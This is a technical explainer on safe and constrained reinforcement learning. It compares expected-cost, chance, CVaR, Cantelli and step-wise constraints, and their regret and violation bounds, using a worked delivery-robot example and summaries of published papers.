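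This can happen even if both constraints have the same threshold. Let d = τ = 1 and p = 0.15. If the robot takes the short route with probability 0.75, it satisfies the chance constraint, because 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. But its expected cost is 1.5, which violates the expected-cost constraint.

What a chance constraint does imply about the mean is

J ≤ d + p(H − d),

because a trajectory costs at most d if there is no breach and at most H if there is one. For d = 1, p = 0.15 and H = 10, this allows an expected cost of up to 2.35.

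An expected-cost constraint can still limit the probability of a breach if the cost is designed for that purpose. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a suitable cost for entering unsafe states, a limit on the expected total cost implies a limit on the probability of entering any unsafe state. The converse doesn't hold there either, so the two problems aren't equivalent.

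### The total cost of a run

A violation bound gives little control over the cost of a single trajectory, but it controls the total realized cost of many trajectories quite well, because random deviations above and below the expected cost tend to cancel out.

Let Cₖ be the realized cost of episode k. The difference Cₖ − J(πₖ) is the part due to luck. Given everything that happened before episode k, its average is zero. This is true even during learning, when πₖ itself depends on earlier luck. Cₖ also always lies between 0 and H. Under these conditions the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits the probability that the luck adds up to t or more over K episodes:

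P( Σ ( Cₖ − J(πₖ) ) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t²/(KH²) ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives t = H√(K ln(1/δ)/2). The J(πₖ) add up to Kτ plus the weak violation, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

total realized cost ≤ Kτ + weak violation + H√( K ln(1/δ)/2 ).

For H = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1,224. If the weak violation is at most zero, the robot's total cost is at most 11,224. Each crowded trip costs 10, so there are at most 1,122 breaches. If the violation bound holds only with probability 0.95, the two failure probabilities add up to at most 0.1, so the conclusion holds with probability at least 0.9.

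The inequality is somewhat loose because it uses only the range of the costs. A direct calculation shows that the half-and-half policy's total stays below about 10,500 in 95% of runs.

The total allowance for luck grows like √K, so the allowance per episode shrinks as K grows. It is 1.2 per episode over 100 episodes, 0.12 over 10,000 and 0.012 over a million. For a single episode it is 12.2, which is more than the maximum cost of an episode, so the formula gives no information. This is expected, because there are no other episodes to offset the luck in that one.

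Weak violation is the right measure when the cost is fuel, wear or money, because a low-cost episode then makes up for a high-cost one. Brantley and colleagues study this kind of problem in what they call the knapsack setting, where the learner has a fixed stock of each resource for all K episodes and must, with high probability, stay within it. In one of their examples, a car has to stop when it runs out of fuel. Efroni and colleagues remark that their setting has no budget in this sense, because learning continues however much cost has built up.

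To keep the total within 10,000 in the example, the robot could aim for an expected cost of about 0.88 per episode instead of 1, which leaves room for the 1,224. Over a million episodes, the margin needed per episode would be almost negligible.

The inequality also lets an inspector who sees the realized costs, but not the policies, bound the weak violation. If 10,000 episodes cost 10,500 in total, which is 500 over budget, the weak violation is at most 500 + 1,224 = 1,724, with 95% confidence.

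### Counting episodes with unsafe policies

As explained earlier, a strong violation of at most B allows at most B/ε episodes with an expected cost of τ + ε or more. Müller and colleagues also bound the number of episodes whose expected cost exceeds τ by any amount. The learner aims for τ − ε instead of τ. Every episode above τ then exceeds the lowered threshold by more than ε, so there are at most B/ε of them. If the strong violation grows like K^α, Müller and colleagues choose ε of order K^((α−1)/2), which shrinks as K grows. The number of episodes above τ is then of order K^((1+α)/2). Leaving out constants, a strong bound of order √K gives 10% of 10,000 episodes, or 3% of a million. Their own bound of K^0.93 still gives 62% of a million.

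*Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) derives a similar count from regret alone. The controller plans ahead at every step, using a model drawn at random from those that fit the data. Its objective includes a heavy penalty for leaving a slightly tightened set of permitted states. The penalty is large enough that an unsafe episode adds at least some amount c to the regret, even after counting any extra reward it earned, so the number of unsafe episodes is at most the total regret divided by c, rounded up. Here too, "unsafe" refers to what happens in expectation, and the theorem assumes that the controller would stay within the tightened limits, in expectation, if it knew the true model.

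None of these counts restricts when unsafe episodes happen. Unsafe episodes tend to come early, when the learner knows least. In simulations of a drone searching for a target in strong wind, Wabersich and Zeilinger found that their controller violated the constraints more in the first episodes than one that always used its current best estimate, but its exploration made later episodes safe. For the robot, a strong violation of 1,000 allows 1,000 always-short episodes at the start, with 200 breaches instead of 100. A good average later does not help the people who are in the robot's way during those episodes.

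The counts also refer to policies, and a trajectory's cost can differ from its policy's expected cost. Four in five episodes of the unsafe always-short policy have zero cost, while one in ten episodes of the safe half-and-half policy has a cost of 10. If the robot runs the always-short policy for 1,000 episodes and the half-and-half policy for the other 9,000, it has 1,100 breaches on average, including 900 in half-and-half episodes, which the strong violation doesn't count.

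### Why forbidding cancellation may not prevent breaches

A trajectory has cost 10 if the robot commits a breach and 0 otherwise, so the expected number of breaches is the total expected cost divided by 10, or (Kτ + weak violation)/10. The table applies this formula to several ways the robot could behave over 10,000 episodes.

| Behaviour | Weak violation | Strong violation | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
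| Always long | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Alternating between the routes | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| The dual algorithm from the earlier example | 1,000 | 5,500 | 1,100 |
| Always short | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The number of breaches tracks the weak violation exactly. Replacing the alternating robot with the half-and-half robot eliminates the strong violation but leaves the number of breaches unchanged.

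This weakens a common argument for strong bounds. Müller and colleagues say that driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't make up for crashing a car into a wall. They are right, but a strong bound still allows crashes that are rare enough to keep the policy's average cost acceptable. Their argument supports a chance constraint, which limits the probability of crashing.

Strong bounds do help when a trajectory's cost depends mainly on the policy rather than on luck. Suppose a different robot has three speeds, and an episode costs exactly 0 at slow, 1 at medium and 2 at fast, with d = 1.5. Over 10,000 episodes, alternating between slow and fast gives 5,000 breaches and a strong violation of 5,000, while always using medium gives zero for both. The weak violation is zero in either case. A strong bound of 1,000 would limit this robot to 1,000 fast episodes if it picked one speed for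 each episode.

But even this protection is lost if the robot may toss a coin between slow and fast at the start of each episode. That policy has an expected cost of 1, so its strong violation is zero, yet it has 5,000 breaches on average. The coin toss moves the variation from between episodes to within each episode, where J averages over it.

### A whole run without a breach

For some costs, such as injuries, the goal may be to have no breach at all. If each episode has a breach with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of no breach in K episodes is

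(1 − p)^K.

The half-and-half robot has p = 0.1, so it has a 35% chance of completing 10 episodes without a breach and a 1% chance of completing 44. The table gives the figures for 10,000 episodes, which a fleet of 1,000 robots would complete in a day if each made ten deliveries.

| Breach probability p per episode | Expected breaches in 10,000 episodes | Probability of no breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
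| 0.01 | 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.000005 | 0.05 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of no breach in 10,000 episodes, the robot needs a p of about 5 in a million, which is 20,000 times lower than that of the best safe policy. A zero-violation theorem with δ = 0.05 also gives a probability of 95% for the whole run, but that is the probability that the theorem's condition holds in every episode. The half-and-half policy meets that condition in every episode, yet its chance of completing the run without a breach is 10⁻⁴⁵⁸.

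During learning the episodes aren't independent, because each policy depends on earlier data. The formula still gives a lower limit if the probability of a breach is at most p in every episode, whatever happened before it. Even without that condition, the probability of at least one breach is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate episodes. For 10,000 episodes with a probability of 0.000005 each, that sum is 0.05.

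If the breach probability p changes from episode to episode, the probability of no breach is roughly e^(−m), where m is the expected number of breaches in the run and each p is small. A breach can therefore be almost certain even if p falls over time. Suppose p were 0.1/√k in episode k, a rate of decrease typical of learning. Over 10,000 episodes these probabilities add up to m ≈ 20, so the chance of no breach is about two in a billion. It would be smaller still in a longer run, because the sum grows like √K with the number of episodes K. To have a 95% chance of never causing a breach, a learner must keep the sum below about 0.05 for the entire run, including the early episodes, when it has the least data.

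Markov's inequality can't establish such a small probability from a threshold like τ = 1. With d = 5, it would require an expected cost about 40,000 times lower, and a few thousand episodes without a breach would not be enough to confirm it.

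## Can a different cost or constraint cap the chance of a bad trajectory?

Yes. If an episode costs 1 when it goes wrong and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the probability that it goes wrong, so a violation bound limits that probability. When cost builds up over many steps, a designer can instead lower the limit on the mean cost, or constrain the tail or spread of the cost. These constraints also cap the probability that the total cost exceeds a given threshold, but they can rule out many policies that already keep that probability acceptably low.

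### When expected cost is a probability

Suppose some states are unsafe, such as a collision or a fall. Charge a cost of 1 when an episode first enters an unsafe state, end the episode there, and charge nothing for anything else. The realized cost C is then 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise, so

J(π) = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure).

With τ = p, the constraint J(π) ≤ τ is the chance constraint itself.

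The strong violation is now the excess failure probability, max(0, P(failure) − p), summed over episodes. The √K bounds for OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, and for CPD-PO, from *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, limit this sum. The expected number of failures is exactly Kp plus the weak violation. A zero-violation theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that every policy fails with probability at most p. Unlike the expected-cost bounds, this guarantee has separate probabilities for confidence (1 − δ) and failure (p).

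Suppose the robot's unsafe state is a crowded route. Then J = 0.2x, and p = 0.01 lets the robot take the short route 5% of the time. If the episode ends when the robot meets a crowd, that trip earns 1 instead of 10, and the best expected reward is 4.21. To let the trip continue, the designer can add a bit to the state to record whether the episode has already failed, and assign a cost only when the bit changes. This doubles the number of states and raises the best expected reward to 4.3.

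A small p requires a lot of data. In OptCMDP's proof, a mistake about the next state can now change the remaining cost by at most 1 instead of H, so the strong violation is at most of order H√(SANK). With S = N = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, this is 200√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the average excess failure probability then falls to 0.01 after 400 million episodes and to 0.001 after 40 billion.

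The regret bounds of the pessimistic algorithms divide by the Slater gap, which is at most p because no policy can fail with a probability below zero. For p = 0.01, the bounds are therefore at least 100 times larger than for a gap of 1.

Some harms depend on an episode's total cost rather than on a single unsafe state. For these harms, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes an indicator cost that is 1 for any trajectory whose total exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is again the probability of a breach. But the ordinary state doesn't record the episode's total cost so far, so this approach needs the budget-augmented state described in the next section.

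### Lowering the limit on expected cost

A designer can also keep the original cost and lower its limit. By Markov's inequality, the breach probability is at most J/d, so any policy with J ≤ pd satisfies the chance constraint. Any CMDP algorithm can enforce this by setting its threshold τ to pd.

For the robot with d = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit is 0.01. Since J = 2x, the robot can take the short route 0.5% of the time, for a reward of 4.03. The chance constraint itself would allow 5%, for a reward of 4.3. Under the lower limit, the robot therefore loses nine-tenths of the reward it could have gained over the long route.

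The loss is this large because Markov's inequality allows for breaches that cost barely more than 1, while the robot's breaches cost 10. It shrinks as d approaches the cost of an actual breach:

| Trajectory threshold d | Limit on J for p = 0.01 | Share of short trips | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.03 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 4.5% | 4.27 |
| any of these, with the chance constraint itself | none | 5% | 4.30 |

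The lowered limit can also rule out policies that never have a breach, because it counts ordinary running costs. A policy whose trajectories all cost 0.5 never has a breach at d = 1, but its expected cost is 50 times the lowered limit. If every policy has some such running cost, there may be no policy that meets the lowered limit.

### Counting unsafe steps

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* assigns a cost of 1 − p/H to each unsafe step and −p/H to each safe one, and requires the expected total cost to be at most zero. The subtracted p/H terms add up to p over H steps, so the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps to at most p.

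This is sufficient because the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe (the union bound). That sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. It equals the failure probability if no episode has more than one unsafe step, and exceeds it otherwise. A crowded trip has ten unsafe steps, so the robot can again take the short route only 0.5% of the time.

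The loss grows with the length of a failure. The humanoid robot in these experiments made 50 decisions per second in ten-second episodes, with p = 0.1. If each failure left it in an unsafe state for one second, the constraint would allow failures in one episode in 500, whereas the chance constraint allows them in one in ten.

The researchers chose this cost because learning tended to stall when they constrained the failure probability directly. A signal that arrives once per episode may be too sparse. They also smoothed the cost so that it rises as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe set, and they discounted later steps. Discounting weakens the guarantee. Over 500 steps, a discount factor of 0.999 raises the cap on the failure probability from 0.1 to about 0.13. A factor of 0.99 raises it to about 3, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

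The training method, RSGF-RL, starts with an update from PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. If the update satisfies an estimated safety condition, the method keeps it. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest update that does. In simulation, RSGF-RL had violations in far fewer episodes than plain PPO. On a squatting task, it was also safer than two standard constrained methods. PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

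The team then ran the policies on real robots without further training. A Unitree G1 humanoid performed whole-body movements, and a small Crazyflie drone avoided obstacles while staying inside its arena. These tests show that the policies transfer from simulation, but the results are qualitative and don't establish a failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the drone fails with probability at most 0.05, its training target, would take 59 flights in a row without a failure. For the humanoid, whose target is 0.1, it would take 29 successful runs in a row. The experiments also don't meet some of the theorems' conditions, including those on step size and the number of sampled episodes.

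### How much reward the sufficient condition can lose

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward lost by limiting unsafe steps instead of failures. Let V₁ be the best reward when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most p, and V₂ the best reward under the chance constraint. Then

V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₁ + λp(H − 1)/H,

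where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the fraction of steps that are unsafe.

The first inequality follows from the union bound. For the second, consider any policy that satisfies the chance constraint. Only its failed episodes contain unsafe steps, so on average at most a fraction p of its steps are unsafe. The stricter constraint limits this fraction to p/H. Raising the limit to p would therefore admit every policy that satisfies the chance constraint, and could add at most λ(p − p/H) to the reward.

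For the robot, always taking the short route adds 6 to the reward and 0.2 to the unsafe fraction, so λ = 30. The theorem bounds the loss by 30 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.27, which equals the actual loss, 4.30 − 4.03. The loss is as large as the theorem allows because a crowded trip is unsafe at every step.

The theorem assumes that the learner can represent every policy. It also implies that replacing the chance constraint with a penalty on failure probability leaves a duality gap of at most the same amount, whereas the gap in an ordinary CMDP is zero.

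### Following the gradient of the failure probability

A policy-gradient method can work on the chance constraint itself if it can estimate how a change in the policy's parameters affects the failure probability. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived what they describe as the first explicit formula for this:

∇P(no failure) = E[ G × Σ ∇log π(aₕ|sₕ) ].

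Here G is 1 if the whole episode stays safe and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the actions taken in the episode. The learner runs some episodes to estimate the gradient, then makes the actions from the safe episodes more likely. The learner needs no model of the environment, so the formula fits into many existing algorithms. The demonstration used a simulated navigation task.

The estimate is noisy when failures are rare. Without G, the expectation would be zero, so the gradient equals minus the average over failed episodes alone. At a failure probability of 1%, only one episode in 100 provides information about what went wrong. Later work by the same three researchers reduces the noise with a learned value function. It also adds a primal-dual algorithm that they prove is safe on average, which is weaker than a guarantee for every episode.

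### Constraining the worst outcomes

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level p is the mean of the worst fraction p of outcomes. With p = 0.01, it is the average cost of the highest-cost 1% of trajectories. The previous section's averages over the highest-cost tenth of episodes were estimates of CVaR at level 0.1.

A CVaR of at most d implies a breach probability of at most p. If more than a fraction p of trajectories had a cost above d, then every trajectory in the worst fraction p would too, so their average cost, which is the CVaR, would exceed d.

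The constraint CVaR ≤ d is never stricter than J ≤ pd, the lower limit from Markov's inequality. The worst p fraction of trajectories contributes p × CVaR to the expected cost J, and the others contribute at least zero, so CVaR ≤ J/p. Any policy with J ≤ pd therefore has CVaR ≤ d. The two constraints coincide for the robot because its other trajectories have zero cost. But the policy whose trajectories all have cost 0.5 has a CVaR of 0.5, so it satisfies the CVaR constraint with d = 1.

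CVaR also accounts for how bad a breach is. With d = 1 and p = 0.01, it allows breaches that cost 1.1 in 0.9% of trajectories, but breaches that cost 10 in only 0.1%. The chance constraint would allow either kind in 1%. The designer may want this extra strictness when breaches mean injuries or damage.

Readers have to check which tail a paper's CVaR averages over. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains the CVaR of an episode's discounted cost. It first defines CVaR as the mean of the worst α fraction, but a later formula in the same section averages over the worst 1 − α. With α = 0.05, CVaR could therefore mean the average over the worst 5% or the worst 95%.

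### Regret bounds with CVaR

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) treats CVaR as the objective. The learner maximises the mean of the worst q fraction of total rewards, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any reward distribution, the regret of the algorithm CVaR-UCBVI has a leading term of order √(SAK/q), which matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The previous general bound was √(SAK)/q, which is ten times larger when q = 0.01. A sharper earlier bound required the total reward to have a density bounded away from zero.

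The smaller terms in the bound still have q in the denominator. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and q = 0.01, the leading term dominates them only after about 160 billion episodes, ignoring logarithms. The result also has no constraint. If we replaced reward with negative cost, the learner would look for the policy with the mildest bad outcomes. For the robot, that policy always takes the long route, however much reward the short route earns.

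*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR in constraints. It applies CVaR to the values at single steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, rather than to the episode's total. The paper proves that its algorithm converges but does not prove a regret bound.

A per-step CVaR doesn't cap the breach probability. The three policies in the earlier two-step task have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same per-step CVaR, but their chances of a trajectory that costs 2 differ. So neither Chen's result nor Lee and colleagues' result bounds regret under a constraint on the CVaR of a whole trajectory's cost, which does cap the breach probability.

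CVaR is also used in two other ways. *Iterated* CVaR assesses risk again at every step, which makes the agent more cautious. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies how many samples it takes to learn under this measure when the learner can sample any action in any state. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the CVaR of the total regret, which is the average regret in the unluckiest learning runs and so, like δ, concerns bad luck in learning.

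### Constraining the mean and the spread

Estimates of CVaR at a small p also depend on a few bad trajectories. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean J and the variance σ² of the realized cost. If J is below d, then

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (d − J)² ).

The right-hand side is at most p when

J + σ√( (1 − p)/p ) ≤ d.

For p = 0.02, the mean must therefore be at least seven standard deviations below d. No inequality that uses only the mean and variance and holds for every distribution can be tighter. A policy with a mean cost of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.04 satisfies the condition for d = 1 and p = 0.01, although its mean is far above the Markov limit.

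Computing the variance of the total cost C requires the expected value of C². If y is the cost so far, a step that costs c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc. This increase depends on y, so the algorithm, Canary, adds the running cost to the state and treats the increase as a second cost. It then limits the size of each policy update, as CPO does.

The advantage of the method is that its estimates remain stable for small p. With N sampled trajectories, the relative variance of the estimate grows like 1/N divided by

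- the actual breach probability, if the learner estimates breaches directly;
- the permitted breach probability p, for CVaR;
- the fraction of trajectories with any cost at all, for Cantelli.

This helps when most trajectories have some cost, such as energy use, but it doesn't help the robot, because nearly all of its trajectories have zero cost when it is cautious.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with p = 0.02, training it 30 times on each. EcoAnt limits the energy a walking robot uses, PointGoal has hazards to avoid, and IcyLake has slippery tiles. The table gives averages over the second half of training. CVaR-CPO constrains CVaR, and CPO constrains the breach probability directly.

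| Task | Method | Breach probability | Runs at or below 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
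| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the safest method on every task, but it earned the least reward of the three. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the limit in as many runs as Canary and earned more reward.

Cantelli's inequality does not fully explain these results. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run converged to a policy that violated the Cantelli constraint, so the inequality did not guarantee a breach probability below 2%. Most of these policies met the 2% limit anyway, because the inequality gives a loose upper bound. The theorem that bounds violations during training does not account for estimation errors, and its bound grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, the value used in the experiments.

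Assuming a convenient distribution, such as the normal, can give a much worse estimate of the breach probability than Cantelli's inequality. In the typical EcoAnt run, the mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. At that distance, Cantelli's inequality allows a breach probability of up to 2.6%, while a normal distribution predicts less than one in a billion. The actual rate was about 0.2%.

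For the robot with d = 1 and p = 0.01, Cantelli's inequality is the most restrictive of these constraints:

| Constraint | Share of short trips | Expected reward | Actual breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit, J ≤ 1 | 50% | 7 | 10% |
| Chance constraint | 5% | 4.3 | 1% |
| Markov, unsafe steps or CVaR | 0.5% | 4.03 | 0.1% |
| Cantelli | 0.05% | 4.003 | 0.01% |

### Limiting every step

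Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, place a limit u on the cost of each step. A state is unsafe if its mean cost c(s) exceeds u. They measure

Step-wise violation = Σ max( 0, c(s) − u ),

summed over every state that the agent actually visits in all K episodes. Unlike J, this sum doesn't average over possible trajectories, and a cheap step can't offset an expensive one. Each unsafe step adds its excess above u. If unsafe states cost 1, safe ones cost 0 and u = 0, the sum is the number of unsafe steps.

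The SUCBVI algorithm treats a state as safe until the data show that its cost is too high. It also records which states each action has led to. Working back from the last step, it marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there could lead to a state it has already marked. In unmarked states, it chooses only among actions that have never led to a marked state.

Violations then have two sources. The agent may visit an unsafe state before it has enough data to recognise the state as unsafe, which adds at most order √(SHK) in total. An action may also lead to a next state that it has never led to before. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each time adds at most H over the rest of the episode. The full bound is therefore of order √(SHK) + S²AH².

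If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed margin m, the bound improves to S/m + S²AH², which grows with K only through logarithmic factors. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and m = 1, it is about 40,000. When the sum counts unsafe steps, the bound also limits the number of episodes that contain one. The half-and-half robot would have about 100,000 such episodes in every million.

This result depends on the strong assumption that some policy avoids every unsafe state with certainty, though the learner doesn't need to know which one. The robot's long route qualifies, but the short route would be ruled out even if it were crowded only once in a million trips. The best permitted reward is therefore 4, and the designer can't accept a small risk to get more. If every route could be crowded, no policy would qualify and the theorem would not apply.

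Rare dangers also take a long time to discover. If a route is crowded once in a million trips, SUCBVI would keep using it until it encountered a crowd. The bound limits the number of such encounters, but not how much harm each one does outside the model.

Violation has to grow when the margins are small. Xiong and colleagues prove that any learner with low regret on all problems has an expected violation of order √(SHK) on some of them. They also compared SUCBVI with three CMDP algorithms, including OptCMDP-bonus. The CMDP algorithms approached the best reward achievable under an expected-cost constraint, while SUCBVI approached the best reward achievable without unsafe steps.

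In their model, cost depends only on the state. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) allows cost to depend on the action and the step as well. Its violation bound is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², and it again grows only logarithmically when there is a fixed margin. The paper also shows that safety constraints can make rewards easier to learn. If the constraints exclude every action with an uncertain outcome, and rewards aren't noisy, the regret on a fixed problem grows only logarithmically with K.

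A limit on the cost of each step can also cap the total cost of an episode. If costs aren't noisy and u = d/H, a policy that never visits an unsafe state keeps the total at or below d in every trajectory. However, this also rules out any step that costs more than d/H, even when the rest of the episode costs nothing.

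## Can a learner satisfy a chance constraint directly?

A learner can satisfy a chance constraint directly if its state includes the cost budget left in the current episode. A chance constraint on total cost then becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint, and CMDP algorithms can learn under it. The larger state makes planning slower but need not greatly increase the amount of data needed. In September 2026, Lu and Yi proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on that amount. Their theorem applies to the policy the learner returns and doesn't cover breaches during learning.

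### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Let b be the trajectory threshold d minus the costs incurred so far in the episode, and let the agent observe the budget-augmented state (s, b). The designer replaces the original costs with a single cost at the end of the episode, equal to 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. As with the cost for entering an unsafe state, the expected cost is then a probability, here the breach probability P(C > d), and limiting it to p gives the chance constraint itself. The best policy for a CMDP needs only the current state and step, so here it needs only s, b and the step.

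In the two-step task from earlier, three policies had the same occupancy measure but different chances of rushing twice. With d = 1, the policy that never rushes twice can be written as a function of the augmented state. At the second step, it rushes if b = 1 and waits if b = 0. A linear program over the augmented states can distinguish this policy from the other two.

Keeping track of the budget can also raise the reward. Suppose a robot chooses at every step between a shortcut that earns 1 and a detour that earns 0.4. Each shortcut step is independently crowded with probability 0.2, and a crowded step costs 1. The episode has ten steps and d = 2. If the robot takes the shortcut until it has met two crowds and then switches to the detour, it never has a breach and earns 8.55 on average. A policy that ignores past costs can rule out a breach only if it takes the shortcut at most twice, so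 it earns at most 5.2.

The idea of letting a policy depend on the accumulated cost as well as the state is older than most of the learning theory. *Saute RL* (2022) credits it to Ott (2010) and to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who showed that minimising CVaR requires such a policy.

### What the CMDP bounds then give

The bounds below are derived from published theorems but are not themselves published. Let M be the number of values the budget can take. If every cost is 0 or 1 and d = 5, the values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and a single value for "exceeded", so M = 7.

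When an episode's total cost is at most 1, OptCMDP's square-root bound on strong violation is of order H√(SANK), where N is the number of possible next states. The simplest way to adapt it is to replace S by SM and to let N be as large as SM too:

strong violation ≤ Õ( H·SM·√(AK) ).

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and M = 7, this is 1,400√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average excess breach probability falls to 0.01 after about 20 billion episodes. If costs are measured in hundredths, M is 502 and the number of episodes rises to about 10¹⁴.

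This bound is much too loose because it doesn't use the fact that the budget changes by a known rule, subtraction. The learner only has to learn the transitions between the original states, and these don't depend on b. So when the robot makes a trip with a budget of 4, it learns just as much about the same trip with a budget of 1.

If the learner pools its visits in this way, then after n visits to an action in a given state and step, its error about the next state changes the predicted breach probability by at most about √(N/n), whatever the budget. Adding up these errors as in the proof for OptCMDP again gives H√(SANK), without M. In the example this is 200√K, the same as for a single unsafe state, and the average per episode falls to 0.01 after 400 million episodes. If costs are random, the learner also has to estimate how often each cost occurs, not just the mean cost, and N becomes the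 number of possible combinations of next state and cost.

Pessimistic algorithms can also be applied to chance constraints. Given a policy whose breach probability is known to be below p, S-OPS would guarantee with confidence 1 − δ that the breach probability in every episode is at most p, when calculated before that episode's coin toss.

As before, this guarantee comes with a weak regret bound when p is small, because the safe policy's margin g is at most p. The regret bound in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* is of order H²X√(AK)/g + HX³A/g, where X counts each state separately for every step. Replacing X by XM multiplies the first term by 7 in the example and the second by 343. With g = p = 0.01, this naive bound gives no useful guarantee on reward until about 2 trillion episodes. Pooling should tighten this bound too, but someone would have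 to redo the proof.

### The closest published results

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published regret bound for learning online in an MDP with a chance constraint on a trajectory's total cost. Several results come close, but each lacks a different part of such a bound.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) combines a chance constraint with regret of order √T over T time steps. It concerns linear systems with quadratic costs. Each of its constraints limits the probability of leaving a permitted region at a single time step. To keep the probability of leaving the region at any point in H steps to at most p, a designer using the union bound would have to limit the probability at each step to p/H. Even then, the constraint would not apply to costs that build up over time.

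Other work makes the probability or the tail the objective. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) maximises the probability of reaching a goal without entering a forbidden state, so it has no separate reward to trade against safety. The CVaR-UCBVI algorithm from the previous section, introduced in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), learns online with a budget-augmented state. This suggests that augmenting the state does not in itself prevent regret bounds, but the algorithm has no constraint.

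*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) combines regret with a chance constraint, but for one-step decisions about which language model should answer a given prompt. Its algorithm adjusts a penalty weight in the same way as the primal-dual algorithms for CMDPs.

For constraints on individual steps, Zuo and colleagues come closest to counting realized failures. Their proof bounds the number of episodes that contain an unsafe action by tracking the first such action in each episode.

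Methods for large or continuous problems usually have weaker guarantees. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the (1 − p)-quantile of an episode's cost to stay below d, which is equivalent to the chance constraint. Their algorithm satisfies it after training. Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, go further. They augment the state and follow a policy gradient with a barrier that grows steep near the limit. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the policy converges to the optimum while the trajectories satisfy the constraint with high probability. Convergence alone doesn't bound the reward lost during learning.

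### A table of breach probabilities

Lu and Yi give the strongest guarantee so far for the policy that a learner returns. They study tasks with no fixed end, where a cost or reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The constraint limits the probability that the total discounted cost exceeds d.

The method fills in a table. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget will have run out by the end, if the agent is in state s at step h with budget b. At the end, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

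q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · q(s′, b − cost, h + 1),

summed over the next states s′, where a is the action that the policy takes at (s, b, h). This is a Bellman recursion, the same backward calculation that gives expected rewards.

When the robot has two steps left and will use the shortcut at both, its breach probability depends on its budget. If the budget is 0, the breach probability at the last step is 0.2, so the probability from the step before is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the budget is 1, the probability from that earlier step is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

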